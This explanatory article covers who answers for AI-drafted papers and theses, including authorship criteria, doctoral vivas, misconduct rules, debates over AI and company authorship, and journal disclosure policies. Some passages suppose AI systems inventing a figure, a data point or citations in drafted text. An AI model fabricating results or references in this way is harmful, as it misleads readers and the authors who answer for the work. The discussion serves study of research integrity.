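# Accountability for AI-drafted work in scientific publishing and doctoral examination

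## What authorship and a doctoral examination are meant to guarantee

Scientific journals, research funders and universities rely on a named person to answer for written research. That person is an author if the work is a journal article, or the candidate if it is a doctoral thesis. Accountability means that this person must explain the work, correct it, and bear the consequences if it is false. These arrangements developed when people wrote the papers and theses that carried their names. AI systems can now draft both, and journals and universities are revising their rules in response.

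Someone who relies on a paper or thesis wants to know that the work happened as reported, that the named person did or directed it, and that this person understands it. Authorship rules and doctoral examinations exist largely to provide this assurance, though for a long time the finished text also provided much of it.

### Authorship and contribution statements

Many medical journals take their definition of an author from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and a person has to meet all of them:

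1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that somebody properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

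The criteria come from ICMJE's *Recommendations*, updated in January 2026. Authors are accountable for more than their own share of the work. They should be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and should have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. The corresponding author should also stay available after publication to respond to critiques and to cooperate if the journal asks for data.

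An author can meet the ICMJE's criterion on writing by reviewing a draft that someone else wrote. A person who only wrote or polished the text does not qualify as an author, because the ICMJE lists writing assistance, language editing and proofreading among the contributions that, alone, earn only an acknowledgement. Authorship in this sense requires a contribution to the research and a willingness to answer for it, but it has never required typing the sentences. The ICMJE keeps chatbots off author lists because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy.

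Journals mostly do not check whether the people listed as authors meet the criteria. The ICMJE leaves that decision to the authors and refers disputes they cannot settle to the institution where the work was done, not to the journal's editor. A list of authors is therefore a declaration by the people on it. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* records growing concern that the criteria are not universal, since contributions differ between disciplines and some papers involve paid specialist writers. *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from ALLEA, the federation of European academies, still applies a similar four-part basis for authorship to all scientific and scholarly fields, but lets a publication specify a different division of responsibility.

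A list of names does not show who did what, so many journals also publish a contribution statement. These statements usually use CRediT, a set of fourteen roles that became a formal US standard in 2022, according to the National Information Standards Organization's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. Some roles cover the research itself, such as conceptualization, methodology, investigation (performing the experiments or collecting the evidence) and formal analysis. Others cover support, such as supervision and funding acquisition. Two cover writing, one for the original draft and one for review and editing.

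Suppose a doctoral candidate, Ruiz, tests whether a polymer coating slows the rusting of steel, with help from a technician, Petrov, and a supervisor, Hale. Their paper might carry this statement:

> Ruiz: conceptualization, investigation, formal analysis, writing – original draft. Petrov: investigation, data curation. Hale: supervision, funding acquisition, writing – review & editing.

Readers who have doubts now know to ask Ruiz or Petrov about the measurements and Ruiz about the statistics. The statement also shows that Petrov collected data but took no part in the writing, so Petrov does not yet meet the ICMJE criteria. The committee advises offering such a person the chance to review and approve the draft. Hale reviewed the draft, but general supervision and funding do not by themselves count as a contribution to the research, so whether Hale qualifies as an author depends on something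 the statement leaves out.

NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* makes clear that the roles are not designed to determine authorship. They also do not measure effort. The ICMJE acknowledges that contribution policies leave open how much a person must contribute, and of what quality, to count as an author. CRediT's original-draft role covers preparing the first draft but does not distinguish between writing it and prompting a machine to write it.

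### How universities examine a doctorate

A doctorate involves more checks than a journal article, and they are spread over years. In North America, students usually take courses, then a comprehensive examination on the field, and then write a thesis. Lemire (2026), in *A thesis isn't enough for a PhD*, describes the courses as relatively easy and says that only a few students fail the comprehensive examination.

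The British route is based almost entirely on the research project. *Characteristics Statement Doctoral Degree* (2020), from QAA, the agency that oversees quality in UK higher education, describes the stages. A supervisor, or increasingly a team of supervisors, guides the candidate throughout. At regular intervals, often starting at the end of the first year, the candidate has to show a panel, including a neutral assessor, that the project is fit to continue. The candidate then submits a thesis containing an original contribution to knowledge. The thesis may be fairly short in mathematics but can run to 100,000 words in more discursive subjects.

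At least two examiners, including one or more from outside the university, read the thesis and normally write separate reports before they confer. They then question the candidate in an oral defence, which British universities call a viva. Usually only the candidate, the examiners and perhaps an independent chair or a silent supervisor attend. Afterwards, the examiners write a joint report and make a recommendation to the university. Only a minority of candidates fail outright, and many more are given corrections to make, commonly within three to twelve months.

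UK examiners do not normally reveal the result before the viva because, according to the QAA, one purpose of the viva is to check who wrote the thesis and whether the candidate engaged in the research it describes. This was already the QAA's official position in 2020, before chatbots could write a thesis chapter. Fawcett (2026), in *Rethinking doctoral assessment for a changing PhD*, adds that candidates can use the viva to explain decisions that do not appear in the thesis.

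Practice varies a good deal between countries. In some continental European systems the defence is a public event with family in the audience, and the result is usually known beforehand. *Preserving doctoral integrity* (2025), a study based on interviews with 21 examiners at three universities, reports that there is no agreed way to conduct a viva. A few British doctorates, mainly clinical ones, replace the viva with continuous assessment and a portfolio.

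Australian universities long examined doctoral theses without an oral. Two or three external examiners read the thesis and sent in written reports, and the university based its decision on those. University of Adelaide's *Oral Examinations* now requires an oral of every PhD student who started from 1 July 2022. That date falls some months before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot have been the trigger. University of Melbourne's *Understanding the viva examination* makes an oral compulsory for doctoral candidates who started from 2025. Melbourne's viva lasts one to two hours, with two external examiners and a chair, and supervisors do not attend. Its stated purposes include assuring the examiners that the work is the candidate's own and clarifying what the candidate contributed to any joint research. Studies of how well oral defences serve these purposes have mixed results and need separate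 treatment.

### Research misconduct

When the named person's account of the work turns out to be false, the institution may have to decide whether that person committed research misconduct. Europe and the United States share much the same core definition, which is fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research or in reporting its results. ALLEA's code defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording them as real. It defines falsification as manipulating materials, images or processes, or changing or leaving out data, without justification, and plagiarism as using other people's work or ideas without proper credit. It lists hiding the use of AI in drafting publications separately, among "other unacceptable practices".

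In the United States the definition has legal force for biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service supports. The Department of Health and Human Services revised the rule in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and its requirements have applied since 1 January 2026. A false statement alone is not enough for a finding of misconduct. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the institution must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

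The definition of research misconduct excludes honest error. When an accused researcher claims honest error, the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) advises institutions to go back to the research record, which can include raw data, laboratory notebooks, progress reports and theses. It also suggests asking whether the researcher seems to understand the science poorly, and whether they can explain how the error arose. If accused researchers say they hold the relevant records but refuse to produce them, the refusal counts as evidence of misconduct.

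The requirement of intent, knowledge or recklessness will matter for AI drafting. An author might submit an AI-drafted results section without noticing that the AI invented a figure in it. Whether this is honest error or recklessness presumably depends on how much checking the author's field expects, which fields are still working out.

### What a finished text used to show

Misconduct proceedings are rare and slow, and most readers never see a notebook, so in practice readers have judged the work by the text. Ruiz's thesis chapter on the coated steel shows how much they could judge that way. The chapter opens with a review of eighty earlier papers, then reports an experiment in which Ruiz and Petrov left sixty steel plates, half of them coated, in salt water for twelve weeks and weighed them every fortnight. It analyses the loss of mass statistically.

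In the literature review, the writing is almost the work itself. A person could hardly write a competent account of eighty papers and their disagreements without reading many of them, so the finished review was decent evidence that Ruiz had read and understood the literature, unless she had paid or persuaded someone else to write it. AI drafting damages this part most, because a system can produce a fluent review that Ruiz has barely read, about papers she has not opened, and it may cite papers that do not exist. An examiner can look up the references to see whether the papers exist, but this won't show whether Ruiz knows what is in them.

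The written analysis was mainly evidence that Ruiz understood her statistics. She had to choose a statistical test, justify the choice, explain why she dropped two plates whose coating had cracked, and interpret the result. People who did not understand their own statistics tended to reveal it in such passages. The analysis was weaker evidence that Ruiz had done the calculations herself, since a statistician might have done them for her. An AI system can now choose the test, write the code and draft the justification. An examiner who has the data can still check the analysis by recomputing the result, but this does not show whether Ruiz understands it.

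The text was always weak evidence that the experiment had been done. Anyone prepared to lie could write that sixty plates sat in salt water for twelve weeks, which is one reason investigators ask for notebooks and raw data. But lying well took knowledge, because the invented weights needed a believable scatter and the account needed the small mishaps of a real experiment. AI drafting makes that easier too. It doesn't change the plates, the notebook, or what Petrov and Hale remember, so investigators can still check the account against them.

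A good chapter was evidence that a candidate had done and understood the work, because writing one took far more effort for a candidate who had not. As an invented example, if 70% of candidates understand their chapter, 80% of those can produce a competent text, and only 10% of the others can, then a reader who sees a competent text should be about 95% confident that the candidate understands it (0.56 ÷ 0.59). If AI drafting raises the 10% to 60% and nothing else changes, the reader should be about 76% confident (0.56 ÷ 0.74), only slightly above the 70% they started with.

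The calculation does not show that candidates who use AI understand less. Ruiz may have had a system draft every paragraph and still be able to defend each one, but the examiner can no longer tell from the text whether a candidate understands the work. The University of Sydney reached that conclusion about its honours dissertations, which are shorter research projects that students write at the end of a bachelor's degree. It holds that neither software nor expert markers can reliably detect AI-generated text of that length, and it requires an oral examination of honours students who start in 2026 or later. *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, an opinion paper from 2026, makes a similar argument about doctorates and recommends that examiners ask exploratory questions that a candidate cannot answer by repeating the thesis.

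Journals find this harder to check than universities do. A thesis committee can question the candidate in person and consult a supervisor who watched the project for years. A peer reviewer usually has only the manuscript, the authors' written replies, and perhaps the data, and an AI system can draft the replies too.

### Editing, drafting and research by agents

The effect of AI on these assurances depends on how people use it. AI-assisted editing means using AI to correct or polish text that a person has already written. If Ruiz writes her paragraph on mass loss and has a chatbot fix the grammar, the claims and reasoning are still hers, and a reader can infer about as much from the paragraph as if a human copy-editor had corrected it. Many rules exempt this use from disclosure.

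AI drafting means having an AI system write passages or whole documents that a person then submits under their own name. Here Ruiz gives the system her notes, or only her spreadsheet, and receives a results section. The experiment may be genuine, and Ruiz may have run it, but the prose is no longer evidence that she understands it.

An AI research agent raises the question of who did the research, as well as who wrote the chapter. An agent plans and runs research steps and writes up the result with little human input. Given Ruiz's data, it might pick a statistical model, run it, try alternatives, search the literature and write the chapter. It seems fair to say Ruiz "directed" this work if she set the question, examined the intermediate results and rejected some of them, but not if she only typed one instruction and waited. An agent that logs every step may, however, leave better evidence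 that the analysis ran as reported than a busy student's notebook would.

The boundaries between editing, interpretation and analysis are often unclear. In one afternoon, a system may correct a sentence, add a sentence of interpretation, and rerun the regression to support it, and Ruiz might honestly describe all of this as editing.

None of these uses makes a paper worthless by itself. Hollow work is a document with the form of research but without sound data, analysis or argument behind it. A careful experiment with an AI-drafted write-up is not hollow. Hollow work need not involve misconduct. If Ruiz's weights are real but her test is meaningless and her review only strings abstracts together, the chapter is hollow even though she fabricated, falsified and plagiarised nothing. People produced plenty of hollow work before AI drafting, but a hollow chapter took nearly as many hours to write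 as a sound one, which probably kept the numbers down.

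## Arguments over who can answer for text written by AI

Most journals refuse to list an AI system as an author, on the ground that it cannot be accountable for a paper. That reasoning became harder to apply in 2026, when AI systems settled well-known mathematical conjectures with little human input and the companies that ran them had to decide whose name to put on the papers. Scholars also disagree about whether people who delegate the writing still understand their work, and whether people can check all the text that AI has made easy to produce.

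### Whether an AI system can be an author

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend the journals' position by separating causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the breakage, but the blame may fall on a parent who was not watching. Similarly, an AI research agent causes the analyses it runs, but Resnik and colleagues deny that it can have duties, because acting on a duty requires understanding it and being internally motivated to fulfil it. They see too little evidence that current systems have the consciousness, moral emotions or personal history this requires. Authors must also consent to publication, and on their view only a moral agent can give valid consent.

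The claim about consciousness is contestable, and Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers require less for moral agency. But much of the practical case for keeping AI systems off author lists does not depend on it. The *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (2023) accepts that a system can offer some explanation of a paper, and a system can also draft a correction. However, it has no job, degree or reputation to lose, so holding it accountable changes nothing for it. This seems a safer reason to exclude AI systems from authorship than a theory of moral agency.

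Human scientists who use research agents have three duties, according to Resnik and colleagues:

1. They must oversee the agent closely, treating it like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who will make mistakes and need criticism.
2. They must disclose what the agent contributed, including whether it designed or ran experiments, and identify the system and its version.
3. They must answer for the research after publication, which includes sharing data, correcting errors and responding to allegations of misconduct.

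The third duty is strict. If Ruiz's agent invented the final weight of one steel plate and she never opened the spreadsheet, Resnik and colleagues would hold her responsible for the fabrication. They regard using AI for research without reviewing the output as reckless, which is one of the states of mind that the US misconduct rule requires. They concede that principal investigators do not usually carry full responsibility for their students' misdeeds, and that a misconduct charge of this kind would be unprecedented. They accept the harsher rule because otherwise nobody would be responsible.

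In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy agrees that an AI system cannot answer for a paper but denies that scientific authorship requires the ability to do so. He offers three options: drop responsibility as a criterion, keep it and substantially revise current practice, or ask each author to answer only for their own intellectual contribution. Current practice does look vulnerable, because Petrov, who weighed the plates, could become an author of Ruiz's paper by reviewing and approving the draft, and would then share accountability for a statistical analysis he might be unable to defend.

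Resnik and colleagues reply that someone has to be responsible when data turn out to be irreproducible or images fabricated. This is a good reason for every paper to have a responsible person, but it does not show that the same person has to get the credit.

### Whether credit and accountability can come apart

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, links credit for a result to responsibility for its correctness. It describes specific people taking on both as one of the values of mathematics, and recommends that both stay with humans. More than 3,300 people had signed it by early August.

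The mathematician Timothy Gowers took part in the workshop that led to the Leiden Declaration but had not signed it by the end of July. He explains why in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, and the mathematician Michael Harris quotes the relevant passage in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*. Gowers imagines an AI that reads the literature, chooses its own problems and solves them, with a computer checking each proof, so that a human would have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales, another mathematician, objects on the same grounds. Both point to the AI-generated counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

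Gowers seems right about credit in such a case, but some responsibility would remain. A computer can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper announces. The Declaration singles out this translation as a source of error. Mathematics is also the easiest case, because readers can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it, whereas in a report of an experiment they cannot check from the page whether sixty steel plates sat in salt water.

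Harris thinks that logic cannot settle the matter, since "author" is a social convention and changing it is a political decision. Particle physicists have made such decisions before. In 1988 the collaboration building a detector at Stanford decided, years before the detector took any measurements, that all its physicists would be authors on its physics papers, and that its engineers would also be authors on the first. In 1994 a collaboration at Fermilab required authors to commit an average of twelve working hours a week. Harris himself thinks an author must intend to be one. He points out that courts spent decades assigning responsibility for the gas leak at Bhopal, and nobody suggested that the tank was responsible.

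In August 2026 OpenAI proposed separating credit for a paper from responsibility for it. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results whose arguments, according to the company, came from its AI system. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which its staff had helped to write up and formalise, but said that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about. Harris reproduces the statement in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, with a comment from one of the Declaration's authors, who called it clever and "extremely political". Harris also notes that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not currently permit collective authorship. Under these rules, OpenAI would have to name people as authors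 to publish there.

Journals already give credit without accountability by acknowledging people who contributed too little to be authors. They have no equivalent for someone who vouches for a paper without having contributed much to it. Resnik and colleagues describe a "no eligible authors" problem, in which an agent does nearly all the work, a scientist reads and approves the draft, and nobody meets the criteria for authorship. They would require humans to contribute more from the start or, failing that, to add something later, such as auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. This is sensible for experimental work, because the added labour also helps check the results. For a machine-checked proof, it could mean inventing tasks so that someone qualifies as an author. Naming a guarantor who claims no credit for the idea would probably be more honest.

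It is hard to find people willing to take the blame for errors in AI-written text without getting credit for the rest. OpenAI gets publicity from a proof whether or not its staff appear as authors, but a doctoral candidate would get very little from this arrangement. A commenter on Harris's post argued that whoever takes the blame for a publication's faults should also get the credit for its merits. In ordinary academic careers, that rule at least gives people a reason to check the work.

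Another approach keeps human authors but changes what they get credit for. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would give no credit for any component of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Authors would still get credit for choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility. Less work will earn credit as the tools improve, so a committee comparing candidates would have to decide which year's tools to use as the standard. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would have universities rely less on papers and judge mathematicians more by talks, discussion and oral examination.

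### Who answers when a company signs

The author lines that appeared in 2026 follow no common rule. In February four physicists published a preprint with Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who appeared as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe. In May the technical paper on the unit distance conjecture named only "OpenAI". Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of some work, a practice that Quanta Magazine reported in November in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

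In *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses the May paper. An OpenAI researcher told him that the result was a company-wide achievement and that it would be wrong to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Fortnow agrees. He compares the paper with the one that verified the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line but lists nearly three thousand people at the end. He thinks OpenAI should do the same if it publishes in a journal, and name at least one corresponding author to handle legal matters.

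A company can do much of what accountability requires. It can correct a paper, keep records of what its model did, and still exist after the staff involved have left. But it needs a person to explain a step of the argument, and intent and recklessness are hard to establish when no individual has signed. Resnik and colleagues note that US patent law has long similarly allowed companies to own patents but not to be inventors. Naming a company along with a contact person therefore seems workable. Naming only a model is worse, because readers have to work out whom to ask.

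Fortnow would treat a released model differently. If an outside researcher uses one to solve an open problem, even with a single prompt, he thinks the researcher should disclose the model's role and the company should not be an author. Two proofs from the same model could then be credited differently, one to OpenAI before the model's release and the other to a professor afterwards. This makes sense if the author line is meant to show who can answer questions about the proof, because only the company can run the model again before release, but it is strange if the line is meant to show who had the idea.

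Company authorship has not ended disputes between people over credit. In September 2026, Axios reported on a quarrel over OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow (*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician, questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned of from his research with an Anthropic employee. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove the employee from authorship because of the employee's job at Anthropic.

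### Whether delegating the prose harms understanding

A person can only answer for a text they understand. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) defines the author as the person who can answer for the text, so he does not think that using AI in itself reduces authorship. In his view, the harm comes if dividing the work with AI erodes a person's capacity to understand, evaluate and redirect it. Many scholars think it does, because they regard writing as part of thinking.

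In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) sets out the case made by Sparrow and Flenady (2025) before replying to it. They hold that universities do more than pass on statements, because students learn to frame an argument and weigh what others tell them by taking part in a practice. A machine-written essay, on this view, delivers the content without that training. Corbin and colleagues (2026) claim, more narrowly, that the essay is a way of exploring uncertainty in which the writer and the text keep changing each other. They want teaching that makes this process visible, and do not propose a return to the old assessments.

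The argument is plausible because a writer's first ideas are incomplete and partly inconsistent, and putting them into a sentence forces the writer to decide what caused what. If Ruiz writes that the coating "slowed corrosion", she has to decide whether her plates show this or only a smaller loss of mass. If an AI system writes the sentence for her, she can easily accept it without making that decision. Checking the draft afterwards does not fully replace writing it, because students learn to notice plausible errors through practice.

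Fourie accepts most of this but denies that it applies equally to everything people call writing. He distinguishes seven tasks, including putting settled content into grammatical form, making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect, and deciding what the evidence supports. A settled description of a method is mostly the first kind of task, while an original argument from unsettled evidence involves the others and is the most dangerous to delegate. He also distinguishes the quality of a manuscript from the ability of its author, since AI drafting can raise one while lowering the other. In his model, an author's judgment next year depends on this year's practice, and delegating the first attempt to put a problem into words reduces that practice.

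The trade-off is different for researchers who write in a second language. Fourie imagines a researcher with good data who takes three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one. Reviewers still complain about her language. AI can remove most of that burden without changing her evidence, but if she asks it to account for the evidence before she has done so herself, she runs the same risk as anyone else. He therefore recommends that authors write their own account first and then use AI for the language.

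The strongest objection to Fourie's model comes from the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who argued in 1985 that content and expression are inseparable. If she is right, Fourie cannot treat drafting and judging as tasks with separate costs. He admits he has no full answer, and limits that part of his model to tasks in which drafting and judging interact weakly.

There is not yet enough evidence to settle the dispute for working scholars. Fourie cites education experiments in which students produced better work with AI and performed worse without it. He also cites four experiments with 3,562 participants in which using a generative model improved performance but lowered motivation when people returned to unassisted work. His prediction that an uncertain scholar will drift towards the framing of a generated draft is untested. Studies of manuscripts measure output and do not show whether the arguments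 improved. The objection seems much stronger for a thesis than for a journal article, because a doctorate is supposed to train the candidate as well as produce a result.

Fourie's own paper is one example of accountability for AI drafting. He discloses that he used several AI systems for literature mapping, derivations, drafting and revision, says how he checked the claims and formal results, and accepts responsibility for any errors.

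### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Even if every author understood their paper, reviewers would still have to check it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that science used to rely on the effort of writing as a rough filter. AI has made writing easier without making checking comparably easier.

Ma's claim about capacity rests on simple multiplication. In an invented example, a field receives 1,000 papers a year and each takes 12 hours to check properly, so reviewers must supply 12,000 hours. If submissions double but reviewers' hours stay the same, each paper gets six hours. Authors also write a paper only once, while every careful reader has to check it again.

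According to Ma, most of the effort in checking a paper goes into judging its validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. Novelty and significance are often easier to judge at first sight. An author knows which evidence supports which claim, and under which assumptions, but the reviewer has to reconstruct those connections from the paper's narrative. An AI-drafted paper may have been written without anyone working them out.

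Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with the paper, a graph of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links showing what supports or contradicts what. Reviewers could then check one short argument at a time. The idea comes from mathematics, where groups split a long theorem into small pieces and formalise them separately, though Ma accepts that other sciences cannot expect the same certainty. Ma has built a prototype.

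Blueprints would probably help reviewers of honest papers, but an AI system that can draft a paper with no substance can presumably also draft a tidy graph for it. A graph with a node for "mass loss over twelve weeks" does not show that anybody weighed the plates.

Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem by itself, because paper mills can keep using poor systems however good the best ones become, and because better generation lets one person produce many more papers, each of which must still be checked separately. The point about paper mills depends on checking continuing to take a lot of work. If a journal had a reliable checker that took little effort to run, it could use it on every submission, whatever system the author had used. Computer-checked proofs already come close to this for correctness in mathematics. It is an empirical question whether AI checkers can do the same for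 experimental papers, and Ma's evidence that they are weak covers only the tools available when the position paper was written.

### A model of authors and reviewers

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a game to study how authors and reviewers might respond to these burdens. Each author chooses between acceptance-oriented research, designed around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Each reviewer chooses between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check. Both people and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

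Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that use proxies. Authors gain B if a paper gets in and pay the cost of producing it. Acceptance-oriented work then has an advantage over exploratory work of

> α + βy, where α = c_T − c_A + BΔ_C and β = B(Δ_M − Δ_C).

Here c_T and c_A are the costs of exploratory and acceptance-oriented work. Δ_C is the chance of acceptance for acceptance-oriented work minus that for exploratory work under careful review, and it may be negative. Δ_M is the same difference under proxy review. For reviewers, the advantage of proxy assessment is γ + κx. The term γ is the time saved at the basic workload, minus the private value of judging carefully and any extra cost of using proxies. The term κ is the further saving as acceptance-oriented papers add to the load. Whichever practice has the higher payoff becomes more common.

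In an invented example, acceptance is worth 10 units and an exploratory paper takes 1 unit more effort to produce. Careful reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 20% of acceptance-oriented ones, while proxy reviewers accept 30% and 60%, respectively. Then α is −1 and β is 5, so acceptance-oriented work has the higher expected return when proxy reviewers do more than 20% of reviews. If γ is −2 and κ is 5, proxy assessment has the higher expected return when more than 40% of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

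Below both thresholds, careful review and exploratory research reinforce each other until everybody does them. Above both, the community moves to proxy review and acceptance-oriented papers. The main theorem is that both outcomes are stable under the same rules, provided that each side's advantage changes sign as the other side changes its behaviour. When a community has crossed only one threshold, the outcome depends on where it starts and how quickly each group adapts. The bad outcome can occur without anyone wanting it, and a single author or reviewer who behaves better is only worse off for doing so.

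The good outcome becomes more fragile when AI makes drafting easier. If AI reduces the effort of writing an acceptance-oriented paper by half a unit in the example, the 20% threshold falls to 10%. If it reduces the effort by more than one unit, the good outcome is no longer stable. Liu and colleagues find that careful audits and rewards for reviewers can reverse the process, and that temporary support can be enough if it moves the community back across the boundary. Adding reviewers or making claims easier to check, as Ma's blueprints are meant to do, could remove the link between easily produced papers and careless reviewing.

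The basic payoffs leave out accountability, since authors gain from acceptance and lose nothing if a paper later turns out to be hollow. In the example, an expected penalty of more than 4 units on acceptance-oriented work would remove the bad outcome. But much acceptance-oriented work is merely safe and dull, and it is hard to see how anyone could fairly punish that.

The model also assumes that authors meet reviewers at random and copy whatever works best for them. The basic version leaves out fixed numbers of acceptance slots and decisions by several reviewers. Liu and colleagues chose their inputs for illustration and describe the result as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any particular conference. Applying the model to a real conference would require measuring how the odds of acceptance for each kind of paper change when reviewers stop checking, and how reviewers' effort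 responds to a heavier load. If proxy reviewers favour acceptance-oriented work no more than careful reviewers do, β is zero or negative and the trap does not exist.

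## The rules of journals, publishers and preprint servers

In January 2023 *Nature* reported that two preprints and two published articles had listed ChatGPT as an author. *Nature* then barred language models from its author lists, and other journals soon did the same. Scholars still argue about the reasons for the ban, but journals have kept it. Since then, editors have mostly been deciding how human authors may use AI and how much of that use they must report.

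Editors rewrote many of these rules in 2026. The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) revised its policy in April and the American Physical Society in June, and the *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) introduced its first policy on generative AI in July. The publisher Elsevier updated its policies in June and explained the changes to authors in August. JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and related medical journals, also revised its policies in August. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026), published on 2 December, outlined further changes to the rules on using and disclosing AI at PLOS, an open-access publisher. These texts are good evidence of what editors require but not of what authors do, and authors seem to disclose AI much less often than they use it.

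### The ICMJE's new section on AI

Many medical journals follow the ICMJE, which in January 2026 added a section on AI to its *Recommendations* and revised its guidance on misconduct. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that journals should require authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the submitted work. It also says that authors should review and edit the output, make sure the text and images contain no plagiarism, and never cite AI-generated material as a primary source. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that a disclosure should name the tool and its purpose, and that every journal should have its own AI policy based on these principles.

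Neither text exempts small corrections. Under a literal reading of the ICMJE text, authors should disclose even a chatbot's punctuation fixes. Journals have had to set their own thresholds for disclosure, and these differ.

The ICMJE also warns that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". It does not list those circumstances there, but refers readers to its sections on corrections and misconduct. It uses "misconduct" more loosely than the US federal rule, which covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Suppose Ruiz, the doctoral candidate who tested coated steel plates, had a chatbot draft her discussion section and told nobody. A journal could correct the paper or treat her silence as misconduct. A US university would find it hard to make a formal finding against her for the silence alone, unless the draft also contained invented data or copied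 text. ALLEA's European code also leaves hidden AI use out of its core definition of misconduct, so the journal would probably be the body most likely to act.

### Who may be an author

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* bar authors from listing or citing an AI tool as an author. JAMA Network has kept its own ban, according to Editage, a company that sells services to authors. *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* (岳, 2026) reports that the Chinese journal *Vocational and Technical Education* went further in July 2026, requiring authors to be natural persons who made a substantive contribution and can answer for the paper. This excludes companies as well as chatbots, so OpenAI could not sign a paper there as it signed its mathematics papers.

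The rules differ more on how much each human author has to answer for. Elsevier and the ICMJE require each author to make sure that any question about the work is properly investigated and resolved. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, makes each author individually and fully responsible for all of a paper's contents, however they were generated. If a chatbot invented a reference in Ruiz's introduction, Petrov, the technician who weighed the plates, would be responsible for it on arXiv, even if he had never read the introduction closely.

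### What authors have to disclose

Elsevier requires authors to place a separate declaration just before the reference list, and it appears in the published article. The declaration should name the tool and state the purpose of using it and the extent of the authors' oversight. Elsevier suggests wording with gaps for the tool and the reason, and a stock sentence in which the authors confirm that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. Ruiz could complete the declaration in a minute by filling the gaps with "ChatGPT" and "improve readability", but a reader would learn very little from it.

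Reiter and Berinsky, in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, ask for the provider and exact version of every tool and treat the label "ChatGPT" alone as insufficient. The version matters because products with the same name can contain models that differ greatly in how often they invent citations. Authors who did not record the version should give approximate dates of use instead. They must also separate uses that shaped the content, such as generating analysis code, from uses that supported the writing, such as proofreading, and state who reviewed the output, for example the principal investigator or a research assistant. Naming the reviewer is the requirement closest to accountability, because it tells readers whom to ask. Authors report all of this in the text or footnotes and in a questionnaire at submission.

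JAMA Network puts AI disclosures in the Acknowledgment section. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) is a summary whose author discloses using AI to research and organise it. It lists what authors must supply: the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, how and where they used it, and a statement that they take responsibility for the content.

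The American Physical Society, which publishes the *Physical Review* journals, requires authors to report the instructions they gave the AI tool, as well as its name, its version and the kind of help it provided, according to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*. The others do not ask for the instructions, which can show whether the author was editing or drafting. "Make this discussion clearer" and "write a discussion of these results" may yield similar paragraphs, but only the first implies that the author had already written one. The requirement seems hard to meet for a long session with hundreds of instructions.

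Elsevier advises authors to save prompts, outputs, logs, and tracked changes or annotated drafts that show how they edited the material, and to be able to produce documentation if an editor asks. These records would give an editor something to check beyond the author's own declaration. Elsevier does not say how often editors will ask.

Elsevier has separate rules for using AI in research and in writing. If Ruiz used AI to prepare the manuscript, she reports it in the declaration. If she used it to analyse the plates or write the analysis code, she must describe this in the Methods section in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

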